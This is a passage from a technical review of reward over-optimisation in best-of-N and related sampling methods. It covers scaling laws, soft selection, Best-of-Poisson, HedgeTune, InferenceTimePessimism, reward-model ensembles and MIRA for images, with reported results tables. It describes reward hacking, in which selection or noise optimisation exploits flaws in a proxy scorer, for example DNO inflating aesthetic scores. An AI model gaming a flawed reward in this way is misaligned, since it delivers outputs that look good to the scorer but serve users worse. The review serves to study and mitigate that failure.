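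The bound levels off but never falls. In this theory, a scoring model that uses its data optimally predicts the chosen answer's gold reward correctly on average, so stronger selection cannot lower the average gold reward. Over-optimisation can occur only when the scoring model falls short of this ideal, as trained networks do on unfamiliar outputs.

### Testing the law with up to 300,000 comparisons

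The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real users. The team paired these answers and used the gold model to pick the better one in each pair, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

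For testing, the same language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The team tried many values of N for each proxy and recorded the highest average gold reward. They fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to these peaks. The table shows R² for four of the ten settings. Tilting, a softer form of selection, gives every answer a chance of being chosen that rises exponentially with its score.

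| Proxy, labels and selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with clean labels but could not separate the two curves for the smallest proxy. The curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they start and end at the same points, they differ in the middle by about 4% of the total rise.

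With clean labels, the proposed law had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, the range given in the paper's abstract. With noisy labels, where chance had reversed about a third of the choices, the R² was 0.95 to 0.96. On the four prompts the team examined, the gold rewards were also not quite Gaussian, with distributions that leaned towards low scores, so the law seems to tolerate some departure from its assumptions.

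The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the gain came from more comparisons or more varied prompts. The judge was a model rather than a person. All the data were text, and nobody has shown that the same law holds for pictures.

### Turning the law into a number of samples

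Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow as log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1 when N is large, so the rule becomes

N ≈ e × pM, or about 2.7pM

Twice as many comparisons would then support twice as many samples.

This rule is less precise than it looks because it comes from the upper bound, while the gain that the proof guarantees corresponds to N ≈ 2.7p√(2M). The two gains differ by a factor of only √2, but the sample sizes can differ far more. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the first formula gives about 8,000 samples and the second about 20.

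The value of p is also hard to determine. Taken literally, it is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. That share would be tiny, since almost no answer to a tax question is relevant to a request for a wedding speech. A scoring model can still learn from one prompt that clear answers beat muddled ones and apply this to another, so in practice p stands for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. Nobody can measure this directly, and it probably varies by prompt.

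The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that someone has already tested. If p stays the same, it cancels out, and doubling the data should raise the best N by a factor of between 1.4 and 2. HPSv3 had about 8.5 times as many comparisons as ImageReward. If the rule held for images and nothing else differed, the best N would be roughly 3 to 8.5 times as large, but with p at 0.01, the ceiling on the gain would rise by only about 12%.

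### Softer selection

Another approach is to keep the scoring model but trust its highest scores less. The strictest test compares such a method with best-of-N at the number of samples where best-of-N performs best. Beating best-of-N when it uses far too many samples is weaker evidence, because best-of-N would also have done better with fewer.

Soft best-of-N generates N candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The best panda picture scores 1 point higher than the middling one, so it is 2.7 times as likely to be picked when λ is 1 and about 150 times as likely when λ is 5. Because the pick is random, the method sometimes passes over a picture with a falsely high score, but it can also pass over an excellent one.

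Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of candidates instead. It draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates one more candidate than that and returns the highest-scoring one. Since μ can take any positive value, the strength of selection can change smoothly. The method also achieves almost the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence. For the same average rank by score, its divergence exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007.

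With μ at 15, Best-of-Poisson generates 16 candidates on average, and the chosen one ranks at 0.938 on a scale from worst (0) to best (1), compared with 0.941 for best-of-16. Best-of-Poisson's efficiency concerns the proxy reward, so it doesn't protect against a flawed scoring model. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, it over-optimised much as best-of-N did.

Both methods need a well-chosen setting, and HedgeTune is a procedure for finding one:

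1. Collect outputs that have both a proxy score and a gold score.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate how the average gold reward would change if selection became slightly stronger.
4. Find the setting at which this change is zero.

For best-of-N, the last step solves

∫ gold(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0

The term 1 + N log u is positive only for roughly the top 1/N of outputs. At N = 50, the procedure therefore compares the gold rewards of the top 2% with those of the rest.

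This makes the gold scores hard to collect, because a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about 20 from the top 2%, and checking larger budgets means judging still rarer outputs. Khalaf and colleagues call the gold scores a one-time calibration and suggest that a stronger model could supply them, but the setting would then fit that model's preferences. HedgeTune also relies on the gold reward having a single turning point. If it has several, the procedure may settle on a lower peak or even a local minimum.

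In the earlier summarisation test, the cautious rule that beat plain best-of-N was soft selection with a well-chosen λ, by about 10%. That lead would shrink against best-of-N with a smaller N. With trained proxies, soft selection held the gold reward at its peak in the runs that over-optimised. In runs where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the scores.

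### Capping the influence of rare outputs

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that best-of-N makes one number do two jobs. A large N is needed to find good outputs, while a small N is the only protection against scoring errors. If rewards run from 0 to 1, they prove that the shortfall from a good reference policy is at most of the order of

C × log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

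Here ε is the scoring model's typical error on ordinary outputs, and C measures how rare the reference policy's outputs are. If they make up 1 in 100 ordinary outputs, C is 100. As N grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The N that balances them grows roughly as 1/ε^(2/3), so halving the error allows about 1.6 times as many samples. This is a worst-case bound, but it also implies that a more accurate scoring model moves the turning point to a larger N.

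Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two jobs separately:

1. Generate N outputs and score them.
2. Choose a cut-off so that the scores' average excess over it, counting lower scores as zero, equals a constant β.
3. Give each output a weight equal to its excess divided by β.
4. Go through the outputs in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

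Suppose four pictures score 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.4, and β is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.8 leaves excesses of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.2 over the four pictures. The weights are 1 and 3, so the best picture is three times as likely to be selected as the second best, and the other two are never selected.

The protection comes from a limit on these weights. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 0.01, no output can become more than about 100 times as likely as in a single draw, even if N is a million. In the earlier example, where one picture in 1,000 is garish, this limit would cut the chance of returning a garish picture at N = 1,000 from 63% to at most about 10%.

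Huang and colleagues tested the method on problems that have a correct answer. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer on GSM8K school maths problems, with Phi-3-Mini generating the answers.

| Scoring model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
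| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

The cautious method clearly differed from best-of-N only with the weakest scoring model, where it prevented a loss but gained little or nothing over a single answer. On two other sets of problems, the error ranges overlapped for every scoring model. The comparison also favoured the cautious method, because the team used the best β for it but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They note that, under their own theory, well-tuned best-of-N should be near-optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, so open-ended tasks could show a larger benefit.

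For a fixed β, the method's guarantee holds however large N becomes, mainly because it usually accepts an output long before a very large budget runs out, and further samples don't affect the choice. A large budget is therefore safe but not necessarily useful. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike, including good ones. They penalise each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the scoring model's internal features on typical answers, then use its prediction error to measure how unfamiliar a new answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no gold labels, although choosing the size of the penalty still requires some way to check the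 results.

With the OASST scoring model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the penalty raised GSM8K accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%. It also raised the highest accuracy at any budget from 79.3% to 82.6%, so it did more than prevent the decline.

Most of this improvement came from preferring typical answers. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the score reached 80.3% on GSM8K at 512 samples. On harder reasoning tasks, it reached 22.1%, against 11.0% for the combined method and 1.7% for the score alone. Typical answers are often correct in maths, but in writing such as a wedding speech, the most typical version is unlikely to be the best.

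### Several scoring models instead of one

With an ensemble, disagreement between scoring models serves as a warning sign. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small models on the same preference data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

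Suppose the five models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 2.4 and 2.5. The second has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0. But its lowest score is 0.2, and subtracting half the variance reduces its average to 0.67, so the first answer ranks higher under both cautious rules.

The team sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation over this range, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, but averaging did over-optimise with those noisy labels. At the full budget, ensembles improved the gold reward over a single scoring model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Some of that gain arose because the single models' gold reward had already fallen from its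 peak. Ensembles still helped when the scoring models were larger or had more data, so they seem to add to those improvements.

Ensembles need gold labels beyond the preference data only to tune the variance penalty, and using the lowest score instead removes that need. But five models have to score every candidate. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and compute as a drawback and seeks to estimate uncertainty with a single model. Models trained on the same choices can also share a bias that makes them agree on the wrong output, and their agreement will look like confidence.

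### What caution achieves for images

MIRA adds a penalty to gradient-based noise optimisation. At each round, it adjusts the noise to minimise

−reward + β × estimated KL divergence

The divergence is between the pictures that the altered noise tends to produce and those that the original noise would have produced. The penalty prevented the drift seen with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) but also removed most of the gain in score. Zhai and colleagues report these averages for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the animal prompts, with the aesthetic predictor as the scoring model.

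| Method | Aesthetic score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Single picture | 5.37 | 0.04 minutes |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 1.6 minutes |
| DNO | 9.04 | 5 minutes |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 5 minutes |

MIRA gained less than half as much as best-of-50 and took three times as long, but its pictures fit their prompts better. Its CLIPScore (here on a scale of 0 to 100) was 26.0, versus 24.1 for best-of-50 and 23.0 for DNO. When MIRA ran for only as long as best-of-50, GPT-4o picked MIRA's pictures on 53% of the 45 prompts, which is indistinguishable from chance.

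Additional compute didn't raise MIRA's score either. As the number of denoising steps grew, DNO's aesthetic score climbed while MIRA's stayed nearly flat, declining slightly. Zhai and colleagues treat DNO's climb as a sign of reward hacking and MIRA's flat score as robustness, but a penalty that prevents most changes would also keep the score flat. A smaller β allows a higher score but weakens the fit to the prompt, and the team used different values of β for different scoring models.

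Ensembles have shown clearer gains for images, though in a less cautious form. Ma, Tong and colleagues ranked 96 FLUX.1-dev images for each DrawBench prompt by aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, and chose the one with the best average rank. A separate vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy, originality and visual quality. The average grade was 84.3 without search, 87.1 with ImageReward alone and 88.2 with the ensemble.

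The ensemble lost its lead on the more specific tests in T2I-CompBench. With 64 pictures per search, ImageReward alone beat the ensemble in all six categories, for example by 0.627 to 0.596 on shape. Ma, Tong and colleagues attribute this to the aesthetic predictor. When it was the only scorer used to select pictures, the shape score fell below that of a single picture. Averaging gives the predictor a third of the weight on every picture, even on tasks it isn't suited to score.
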